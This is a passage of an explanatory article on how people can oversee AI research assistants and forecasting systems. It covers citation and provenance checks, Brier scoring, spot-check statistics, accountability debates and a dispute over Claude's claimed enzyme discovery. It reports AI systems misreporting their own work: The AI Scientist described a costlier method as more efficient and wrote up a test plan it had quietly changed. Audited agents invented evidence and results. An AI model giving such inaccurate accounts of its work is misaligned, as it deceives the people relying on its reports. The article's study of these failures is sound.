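# Human oversight of AI research assistants and AI forecasting systems

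## What AI research assistants and forecasters produce, and how their output can be checked

An AI research assistant searches for sources on a question, reads them and writes a summary or report with citations. Some also carry out parts of a study, such as writing and running the code for an experiment. An AI forecasting system gathers evidence on a question about the future and gives a range or a probability, such as a 70% chance that a merger closes by March. Both run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

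Human oversight of these systems means the arrangements by which people check the output, decide what to do with it and answer for the consequences. People disagree about what those arrangements should be. Some want a named person to check every output, while others put the duty on the institutions that use the systems and the companies that supply them. Others would judge a system by how its past output scored, or give the checkers organised opposition and machine help. The choice depends partly on where errors enter and how soon anyone can see them.

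### How a research assistant turns a question into a report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one commercial design in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The system consists of several agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search in a loop. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and divides the work among subagents. Each subagent runs its own searches, evaluates the results, refines its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and either orders more searching or stops. After it stops, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong.

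The citations are therefore added after the text is written. OpenScholar, a system for scientific literature, has a similar last step. According to *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), it retrieves passages, drafts an answer, generates up to three criticisms of the draft, searches again where needed and revises. The final stage adds citations to statements that lack them and removes nothing, so a weak statement can stay in the report and be given a citation.

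Errors can begin at the planning stage. Anthropic's engineers found that a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led one subagent to research the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A report based on a misread question may be accurate in every sentence without answering what the user asked.

The search step can leave out a study that matters, which is hard to check for because the finished report contains no trace of the omission. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions consistently picked pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers that ranked lower, and the company added rules on source quality. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports from systems of that year into 14 types. Not gathering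 enough outside information accounted for 16% of the failures, the second-largest share. This figure doesn't measure how often a report fails. Language models did much of the sorting, and experts checked samples.

An AI system can also cite a real source that neither states nor implies the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the way many systems retrieve text by similarity of subject. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" brings up papers that mention X and Y, whether they show a benefit, refute it or study something else. The paper's example is ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. The paper is a perspective piece that takes its cases from other people's work, but the mechanism is plausible and easy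 to recognise in practice.

AI research assistants may invent content when drafting. Fabricated content was the most common type of failure in the OPPO team's count, at 19% of failures. It consisted of professional-sounding terms, methods or references that had no basis. Newer models still fabricate, some much more than others. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) audited 800 analyses by eight combinations of model and supporting software on real research tasks. Instances of invented evidence ranged from 13 for GLM-5.2 to 61 for GPT-5 mini. Instances of invented results ranged from 3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 for Qwen3.7-Max.

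An AI research assistant can overstate a conclusion without inventing anything. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case involving The AI Scientist, a system by the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes them up. The task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy and computation both increased, but the system's manuscript described the result as improved training efficiency. In *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research tasks, failures clustered at steps where models let prior knowledge override the evidence they had or drew conclusions that their own reasoning did not support. Unsupported conclusions were more common at steps that depended on a longer chain of earlier steps.

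Many designs include a reviewer agent to catch these errors. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer. It can then confirm that the report is internally consistent but miss that the original plan was wrong.

### How a forecasting system arrives at a probability

*LEAP* (2026) describes recent forecasting systems as combining decomposition, retrieval, several forecasts and a statistical adjustment. Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones. For example, the question of whether two companies will merge by March can be split into whether the shareholders will approve, whether a regulator will object, and how often similar deals fall through. That last figure is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases.

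Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe the remaining steps of a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research the question separately, choosing each search based on the results of the last, and each agent produces its reasoning and a probability. A supervisor agent identifies where their reasoning disagrees and runs further searches to settle the disputed points. Its revised probability replaces the plain average of the ten only if it rates its confidence in the revision as high. A formula then adjusts the result.

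Another forecasting bot, described in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), produces three estimates from three prompts: an outside view from similar cases, an inside view from the specifics of the question, and a contrarian view. It averages them, generates a critique of the average, and sets the final number. In Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the model keeps a record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. The model updates the record after each search, and the system averages five separate runs.

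Forecasting models can also misread questions. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked models whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without any news, one model took MATS for a recurring academic programme and correctly answered yes. When given news snippets, it took MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered no.

The evidence can also be stale, missing or thin. One of the worst errors in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) was a probability of 0.20 for a takeover that went through. The model reasoned coherently from its input, which included a bid that had lapsed in 2019 but not the live offer of 2025. Karkar and Chopra describe a model that correctly predicted that American tariffs on China were unlikely to pass 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines describing the rise as likely.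 A model's memory can also supply bad evidence. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that forecasts that strayed from market prices were associated more with confident false recall of past facts than with missing knowledge.

Running the system many times helps only to the extent that the runs make different errors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research in which leading models' forecasts were highly correlated, so ten agreeing agents may be worth far fewer than ten independent opinions. It is also unclear how best to combine the forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that a model asked only to weigh the forecasts did worse than a plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight, while a supervisor model that also ran searches did better. When Murphy tried their method in preliminary tests, it did worse than the plain average.

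The last step corrects a badly calibrated probability. Alur and colleagues report that language models give forecasts too close to 0.5, so an event with a true chance of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. Their remedy, Platt scaling, moves forecasts away from 0.5. It converts a probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies that by a constant (they use √3, about 1.73) and converts the result back into a probability. A forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.81, and one of 0.40 becomes 0.33. The formula uses no information about the event, so it moves a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 further from the truth. Murphy found no clear overall gain from such corrections with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, which suggests that a correction made for one model should be tested again before it is used on that model's successor.

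### What a checker can see today and what has to wait

A summary can be checked as soon as it is written because its sources already exist. Anyone with access to them can do a provenance check, which means tracing a claim back to its source to see that the source exists, says what the summary claims and deserves the weight the summary gives it. The check is slow. Rasheed and colleagues argue that as reports become easy to produce, the main effort shifts from reading them to finding which passage is meant to support which sentence. The check also covers only the sources cited, so finding a missing study requires a separate search. A summary that accurately reports a poor study will pass unless the checker also evaluates the study.

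When a system makes a forecast, the fact that would settle it does not exist yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines forecasting as a task whose target becomes observable only after the system has issued its forecast. For example, nobody can score a forecast of next year's inflation until the question resolves next year.

A checker can still inspect much of what lies behind the number. Comparing the system's reading of the question with the exact rule by which it will resolve would have exposed the mistake about the trucking show. Looking up whether the facts are current would have exposed the lapsed bid. The checker can also ask whether the base rate comes from cases that are really alike. It also helps to see the separate runs, because an average alone hides how much they differ. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs started from 0.5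 and diverged as different searches turned up different evidence, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

Such a review can show that a forecast rests on a mistake, but not that the probability is right. Xu and colleagues caution that coherent written reasoning may not reflect how the system reached its conclusion, and that this is especially hard to detect while the outcome is unknown.

### Scoring a forecast: the Brier score and calibration

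Once a question resolves, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after G. W. Brier, who published a paper on it in a meteorological journal in 1950. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

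The table gives the penalty for several forecasts of the same event. Its last column shows the average penalty over many such events if each has an 80% chance of happening.

| Forecast | Cost if it happens | Cost if it does not | Average cost if the true chance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
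| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, average Brier score by stating the true probability. Hedging and overconfidence both raise the average, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for forecasts that provide no information.

The squaring also explains why forecasting systems average their runs. Suppose two runs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while their mean forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. If the event does not happen, the mean forecast still does better, with a squared error of 0.49 against an average of 0.53 for the two runs.

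A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen: of the events to which it gives 70%, about 70% happen. One common measure groups forecasts into bands by stated probability, takes the gap between stated probability and actual frequency in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If 30% of the events in a set happen, a system that answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Its Brier score is 0.21. A system that correctly gives half of the same events a 10% chance and the other half a 50% chance is just as well calibrated and has a better Brier score of 0.17.

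A single case is not enough to judge a forecaster. An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will regularly get a Brier score of 0.64 on such events. Over ten independent events at 80%, that forecaster has an 89% chance of at least one miss and about a one in eight chance of four or more. Over a hundred, forty misses would be strong evidence that the probabilities were wrong, since a result that bad would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The events must be independent for these figures to hold, because twenty questions that all depend on one election provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one question than of twenty.

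A single outcome still gives some information. If one system forecast 0.8, another forecast 0.4, and the event did not happen, that result was three times as likely under the second forecast as under the first (0.6 against 0.2). One case can be nearly decisive when a forecast is extreme, because a forecast of 1.00 allows for no misses. Perhaps for that reason, Murphy's system limits the forecasts it submits to between 0.02 and 0.98. A good score on one case is equally weak evidence that the forecast was well founded. If the takeover with the lapsed bid in its file had collapsed, the forecast of 0.20 would have scored well despite being based on the wrong offer.

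### Automation bias, and the difference between checking, deciding and answering

People who review a machine's output may accept it without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. They may act on something the machine got wrong, as when a reader passes on an invented reference. They may also miss something because the machine did not flag it, as when a reader never asks about a missing trial because the summary looked complete. Relying on a system can be reasonable if it has a good record on the task. The term applies only when people trust the system more than they have grounds to.

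"Oversight" also tends to combine three duties that can fall to different people. Suppose a forecasting system gives a town a 20% chance of a flood this spring. An engineer checks the output by confirming the river readings and the base rate. The council decides whether to act on it, which also depends on costs and benefits outside the forecast. If a temporary barrier costs €50,000 and would prevent €1 million of damage, it is worth having at any probability above 5%. Correcting the forecast from 20% to 12% would therefore not change the decision, but correcting it from 6% to 4% would. When someone later reviews the result, the absence of a flood does not by itself show that the forecast or the decision was bad.

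Accountability for harm is a separate duty. If a system put the risk of a flood at 2% when the true risk was high, and the area then flooded, residents may blame the council that chose to rely on the number, the engineer who approved it, or the company that sold the system. Whoever pays damages or loses a job may not have made the mistake or been in a position to find it. It is often unclear which of these duties someone takes on by signing an AI-written report.

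## The view that a named person must check each output

On this view, a named person must review each AI-written summary or forecast before anyone relies on it, decide whether it is good enough, and accept the blame if they approve a bad one. Journals and intelligence agencies held whoever signed a document responsible for it long before AI systems wrote reports, and supporters of this view would keep that rule.

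### The case for a named checker

An editor who doubts a sentence in a review can ask the author which study it rests on, why that study counted for more than another, and how the author checked it. The editor can then compare the answers with the author's notes. A language model will also answer these questions, but by generating new text. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the processing that turns evidence into a conclusion leaves no lasting record, so nobody can compare the model's later explanation with what happened.

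A person on the project also knows things that the documents leave out. In *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly*, Du gives an example from urology, the field of his doctoral research. Some studies of treatments for sexual function measure improvement while patients are still taking the treatment, and others measure recovery after they stop. Both results fit under the same heading in a spreadsheet, and statistical software will average them, but a clinician knows that they are different outcomes.

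A named person has a motive to check each output because they will be blamed for its errors. An invented reference can damage a researcher's reputation, while a company whose tool writes a million reports loses little from one bad reference. Naming one person also prevents the common problem of each member of a group assuming that someone else has checked.

Du warns that careful checking is needed to guard against "premature coherence", when unfinished work suddenly looks complete. While rebuilding a review, he found an old conference abstract in his team's files with precise study counts and pooled results. He looked for the record of how the team had selected the studies, the analysis code and the reference behind each number, but found no trail he could verify. The figures may have been right, but his team marked them as unverified and started again. An AI tool helped draft his article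 about the experience, and he states that he checked each example and link and takes responsibility for the text. This is one researcher's account, and he does not report how many errors his checks prevented.

The argument from blame is incomplete, because a motive to be careful doesn't help checkers who lack the time or access to act on it. Someone who must sign forty reports a day will be blamed for errors that nobody could have found at that pace. Whether checkers with enough time catch the errors is a separate, empirical question.

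### What the rules demand

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. These four organisations publish evidence syntheses, which gather and combine the studies on one question by a set method. Authors may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour or integrity of the work. They remain accountable for the content, methods and findings, and for the decision to use AI.

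Authors should also declare any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement. That includes deciding which studies qualify, extracting data, rating the risk of bias and drafting text about how strong the evidence is. They generally don't need to declare help with spelling and grammar. The declaration should give the tool's name, version and date of use, the reason for trusting it, its known limitations and any interest the authors have in it. Authors should also describe whatever they did to verify its output.

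These rules do not require a person to check each output. Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to cite published evaluations to justify a tool and, where doubt remains, to pilot it on their own material. A team that used AI to screen 5,000 abstracts could apparently comply by testing the tool on some of them, without anyone checking all 5,000. The team could decide how much to check by hand, but its members would still be accountable for the whole result, including every study that the tool wrongly excluded.

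The joint statement is based on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for everyone involved in evidence synthesis, including the companies that make the tools. RAISE is still being revised. According to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, it grew from a single paper in September 2024 to a set of three in summer 2025, which the team then updated twice and submitted to a journal. The team was due to present the newer guidance in April 2026 at the National Academies webinar *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*. The joint statement drew on version 2.1 while it was still in development, and it directs authors to the current version. According to training slides from Cochrane, RAISE gives duties to organisations as well as individuals, and organisations' duties include monitoring their own use of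 AI.

Journal rules on authorship are stricter about who can sign. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Since 2023 its recommendations have excluded chatbots from authorship, on the grounds that they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors must review the software's output and be able to say that it contains no plagiarism. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers, took the same position in 2023. It added that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright because it is not a legal entity. Authors are responsible for the whole manuscript, including any part a tool wrote.

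US intelligence agencies work under comparable rules for the analysis they give to policymakers. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish reported information from their own assumptions and judgements. It also defines probability words, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Directive 206, also revised in 2015, requires analysts to cite the significant information on which their judgements depend and describe what affects a source's reliability. Neither directive mentions language models, but both set standards for the finished product, so an analyst who passed on an AI-written assessment would have to meet the same standards as one who wrote it alone.

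Courts have applied a similar principle to lawyers who cited cases invented by AI, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk.

### The provenance check, step by step

The named checker's main method is the provenance check. For example, a health authority might read in an AI-written report that home visits by nurses halve hospital admissions among older people, with a trial cited as the source.

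The checker looks up the trial by its title and identifier to confirm that it exists, because a system may have invented the reference or attached a real identifier to the wrong paper. This takes a minute or two and needs no expertise. Passing this check proves very little, since the trial may be about something else.

To decide whether the cited passage supports the claim, the checker finds where the paper reports the result. Of 40 patients who received visits, 10 returned to hospital within 90 days, compared with 20 of the 40 who received none. Before Du takes a number from a study, he writes a sentence stating which patients it describes, what they were compared with, the outcome, the time and the kind of effect. Here he would write that visits halved readmissions within 90 days among patients who had just left hospital after heart failure. The report's claim was broader, covering older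 people in general and admissions of every kind.

**Is the claim stronger than the source allows?** For each major finding, Du writes down what the evidence shows, the strongest claim it supports and a claim it does not support. The strongest claim here is that heart-failure patients in one small trial went back to hospital half as often if nurses visited them. The report should be rewritten to say only that. This kind of overstatement is easy to miss because the citation is real and the number is correct. Other common forms are treating an absence of reported harm as proof of safety and an association as a cause.

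The checker then judges whether the source is sound by looking at how the trial assigned patients to the two groups, how many dropped out, who paid for the trial and whether the journal has retracted the paper. If the report cites a second paper in support, the checker also needs to know whether it is independent of the first. Du describes a cancer project in which a paper that seemed to confirm a finding had reused an earlier public dataset. Counting both papers would have made the finding look better replicated than it was. He now keeps a ledger that links each paper to its group of patients and its dataset.

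To find what the report left out, the checker runs a new search based on the question rather than the report. In this example, the search might find two larger trials that found no effect from home visits.

Searching also has no natural end. In one of Du's reviews, searches of three databases produced 9,643 records, which his team reduced to 5,032 candidate groups by merging exact duplicates. The team still did not begin screening, because it had another database to search and nobody independent had reviewed the search strategy. People working alone also miss studies. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and they suggest that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer.

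Checking in this order saves work, because nobody needs to assess the quality of a trial that does not exist or is about something else. The later steps also generally require more expertise. A librarian or software can do the first step for a report on any subject, but judging whether a trial is sound takes training in the field.

A person checking a forecast can trace the facts that the system gives as reasons, but not the step from those facts to the probability. Directive 203's separation of information from judgement helps by showing the reader which part the checker has verified and which part the checker only endorses.

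### Why a log of the system's actions is not enough

Rasheed and colleagues argue that research systems should find the passage that supports each sentence, which is the slow part of checking. They call this goal claim-level auditability. By their definition, a system is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the report, a record linking its claims to evidence, and the cited sources. A system does not meet this definition if reviewers have to rerun its experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs.

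The proposed record is a graph, a network of entries joined by labelled links. Each source, step of reasoning and claim in the report has its own entry, and the source entries include an excerpt and the time of retrieval. Each label shows whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and supporting links also have a strength score. A checker can start from a claim and follow the links back to the source excerpts.

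Rasheed and colleagues define four measures on this record:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source really supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts among the sources that the report discloses |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

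Their constructed example is a report on whether language models answer more accurately when they look up documents first. It makes three claims from four sources. The first claim, a gain of 14% to 18% in accuracy, has a source. The others, that the method is best for all factual tasks and that the gains hold for models of every size, do not follow from the evidence, so coverage is one in three. Only one of the four citations supports its claim, so soundness is 0.25. Two of the sources conflict with claims in the report, which mentions neither conflict, so transparency is zero. A reader who saw only that the report had citations would miss these problems.

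Many systems keep a log of the searches they ran, the pages they opened and the code they executed. A log can show that the system opened a paper, but not which sentence of the report depends on that paper or whether the paper supports it. If the log for the report on home visits lists 140 pages, the checker still has to work out which of them the claim about admissions relies on. Running the system again does not help much, since the model may make different choices the second time.

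The AI Scientist wrote a manuscript that presented a training method as more efficient, although the method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer to run. Rasheed and colleagues report that the logs recorded what ran and what came out, but not why the system treated higher accuracy as efficiency. Independent evaluators had to reread the code and trace the logs by hand, which took about as much expert time as doing the research themselves. A link from the word "efficiency" to the measurement behind it would have led a reader directly to an accuracy score.

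Logs are still worth keeping. In another case from the same evaluation, The AI Scientist planned to test several settings of a procedure, later changed its code so that it effectively tested only one, and then described the original plan in its write-up. Comparing the write-up with the plan would not have revealed the mistake, but the code that ran did.

Two objections to the proposal are that such graphs take too much work to maintain and that verifying claims during writing slows the system down. Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking by hand afterwards takes more work. That seems likely for a long report that people will rely on, but less likely for a quick answer that nobody will reuse. A harder problem is that a model would usually both create and score the links, so if it misreads a paper, the record will contain a high-confidence link to a passage that does not support the claim.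 The proposal also does not include a trial of whether human checkers work faster or catch more errors with such a record. It is easier to believe in a more modest benefit, that a link to an exact passage lets a person find a bad citation in one minute instead of ten.

### What a spot check can find

Few people check every citation in a long report. They usually check a sample instead. Suppose a report has 60 cited claims, 3 of which are unsupported. A checker who picks 10 claims at random has about a 43% chance of picking at least one of the unsupported ones.

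The checker misses all three bad claims if they are all among the 50 that the checker does not check. The chance of that is 50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58, or about 0.57, so the checker has a 43% chance of finding at least one bad claim. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one bad claim | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 0.4% |
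| 20 | 71% | 3% |
| 30 | 88% | 12% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most to someone who has to sign the report. Checking half of the claims will probably reveal that something is wrong, but seven times out of eight it will miss at least one bad claim. To have a 95% chance of finding all three, the checker would have to examine 59 of the 60. A spot check can therefore help someone decide whether to trust a report, but it is a poor way to repair one. Finding a bad claim is a reason to check everything or send the report back, not to correct that claim and sign the rest.

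Finding no errors in a check of ten claims is weaker evidence of a report's accuracy than it seems. If 12 of the report's 60 claims were bad, the check would still miss all of them about 9% of the time. If only one were bad, the check would miss it five times out of six.

The figures in the table also depend on checkers recognising every bad claim they look at. If they recognise only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of ten falls from 43% to about 23%. Even someone who checked all 60 would then miss all three bad claims one time in eight.

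Instead of selecting claims purely at random, a checker can verify every claim on which the conclusion depends and sample the rest. If the recommendation to the health authority depends on 8 of the 60 claims, the checker should do a full provenance check on all 8, whatever else is checked. The checker must identify these claims from their own reading of the argument. If the system chooses them, any error it makes about which claims matter will also affect the check.

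How much of this checking is practical depends on how long it takes. At six minutes a claim, a report with 60 claims takes six hours to check, and many organisations would refuse to pay for that on every report. If links to exact passages cut the time to two minutes a claim, the full check takes two hours. Requiring a person to check each output is much more realistic at two hours than at six, so the design of the report matters a lot to this view.

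### Tracing where an idea came from

Checking where an idea came from is harder than checking a citation against a document, as a dispute that began in September 2026 shows. Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously undescribed system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, together with a partner gene and a long series of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system from which scientists developed gene editing. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

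Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed the repeats next to an enzyme gene, measured their spacing and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, the enzyme was already known, but the arrangement around it was new. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

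Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The material he shared through his private account included drafts of his dissertation and analyses. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he does not claim that Anthropic took the work deliberately, saying "I cannot demonstrate that". He thinks that either information about his work reached the model through training or, more plausibly in his view, the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

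Coincidence is a third possibility. Scripps News reported that Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN it is not unusual for separate groups to reach the same result. He also pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, which gives some support to Mestre's doubts about how little direction the agents had.

The ordinary provenance check cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the agent's literature search could only find published work and Mestre's was unpublished. Anthropic's main evidence is the session transcripts. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these show Claude examining the DNA sequences directly and recognising the unusual repeats. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during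 the session, but not of whether something in Claude's training had made it more likely to notice that pattern.

The full instructions to the agents and the history of earlier attempts would show how much the scientists steered the search. Training records could show whether the data included material from Mestre's account. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show that his group had the finding first, but not that the model learned it from them. A stronger test would be to rerun the search with a model whose training ended before he shared his work. If that model found the same system from the same instructions, his files could not have been necessary for the discovery.

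*Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), a Russian news report from November, describes a second overlap. Anthropic published work on vaults, hollow protein structures found in cells, and Mestre said he had been developing software to model how similar proteins assemble in bacteria and viruses. He had again used Claude, and he called the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analyses. A second overlap is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show how either one arose, particularly when both sides work on related problems.

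The title of the enzyme paper credits the discovery to autonomous agents, but all six listed authors are people, as journal rules would require. Under those rules, authors are responsible for originality as well as accuracy. A university author who used Claude in the same way could check every citation in the paper and still have no way to learn whether a key idea came from a stranger's unpublished files, because the training records belong to the supplier.

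## The view that responsibility belongs to institutions and suppliers

An author who cannot see a supplier's training records cannot answer for what they contain. Supporters of institutional responsibility apply the same reasoning to many other problems. The person who checks an AI-written report usually did not choose the system, set the deadline or decide how many reports to check in a day. Managers and suppliers made those choices, so they are better placed to prevent errors. On this view, making the checker responsible creates the appearance of control and shifts the blame to the person least able to prevent the error.

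The best-known arguments for this view predate today's AI research assistants. They concern risk scores, aircraft and power plants, so they apply to these assistants only where the person checking the output is in a similar position.

### What rules requiring a human achieve

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 manuals, court rulings and similar documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stressed that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, which generally meant that reviewers could disagree with the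 system, understood how it worked and weighed other evidence.

Green objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without thinking. Discretion does little good if people use it badly, and he cites experiments in which they followed wrong advice and rejected sound advice. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful". And agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

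This mismatch is a serious problem for AI forecasts, because judging a probability can be harder than estimating one independently. It matters less for citations, because a checker can open a cited paper and see that it concerns a different drug without being a better researcher than the system. Checking whether a report has missed important studies is closer to the situation Green describes, because the checker has to repeat much of the search.

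Human review can still make a large difference. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is not a precise measure of the reviewers' effect. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. But the 44% error rate among reviewed accusations suggests that the system itself needed fixing.

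Green also argues that the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and if it does change some, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to influence sentencing.

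Suppliers can benefit from the same contradiction. A company might advertise a research assistant as more thorough than a human team while telling customers in its terms of use to verify everything. Customers who check everything lose much of the time they paid to save, and those who don't will get the blame for any errors.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who had little control over an automated system but absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

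One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed, then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the failures, but had chosen to keep the reactor running.

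Elish also examines the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. The plane's angle to the airflow then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft.

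Elish accepts that the operators' and pilots' actions contributed to both accidents, but she objects that public accounts focused on the last people to act. She saw the same pattern in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's standard automatic braking was switched off. The driver may also have been streaming a television show.

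Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and its manufacturer took the blame for faulty software. Elish notes that the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first one, by which time months of inquiry had established the cause. An organisation that wants to assign blame fairly should therefore investigate before it names anyone.

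These cases illustrate the concept, but they can't show how often what it describes happens. They also concern public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Even so, research offers a clear parallel. If a report contains an invented reference, readers will know who signed it, but not how many other reports that person had to check that day or whether the supplier already knew about the fault.

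Blaming the wrong person can also leave the cause in place. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The display showed which station controlled the steering in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. It later decided to replace the touchscreen controls.

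### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often require a "human in the loop", meaning a person involved in an individual algorithmic decision, without saying what that person is for. They identify nine possible roles. The examples in the last column apply these roles to an AI-written report.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
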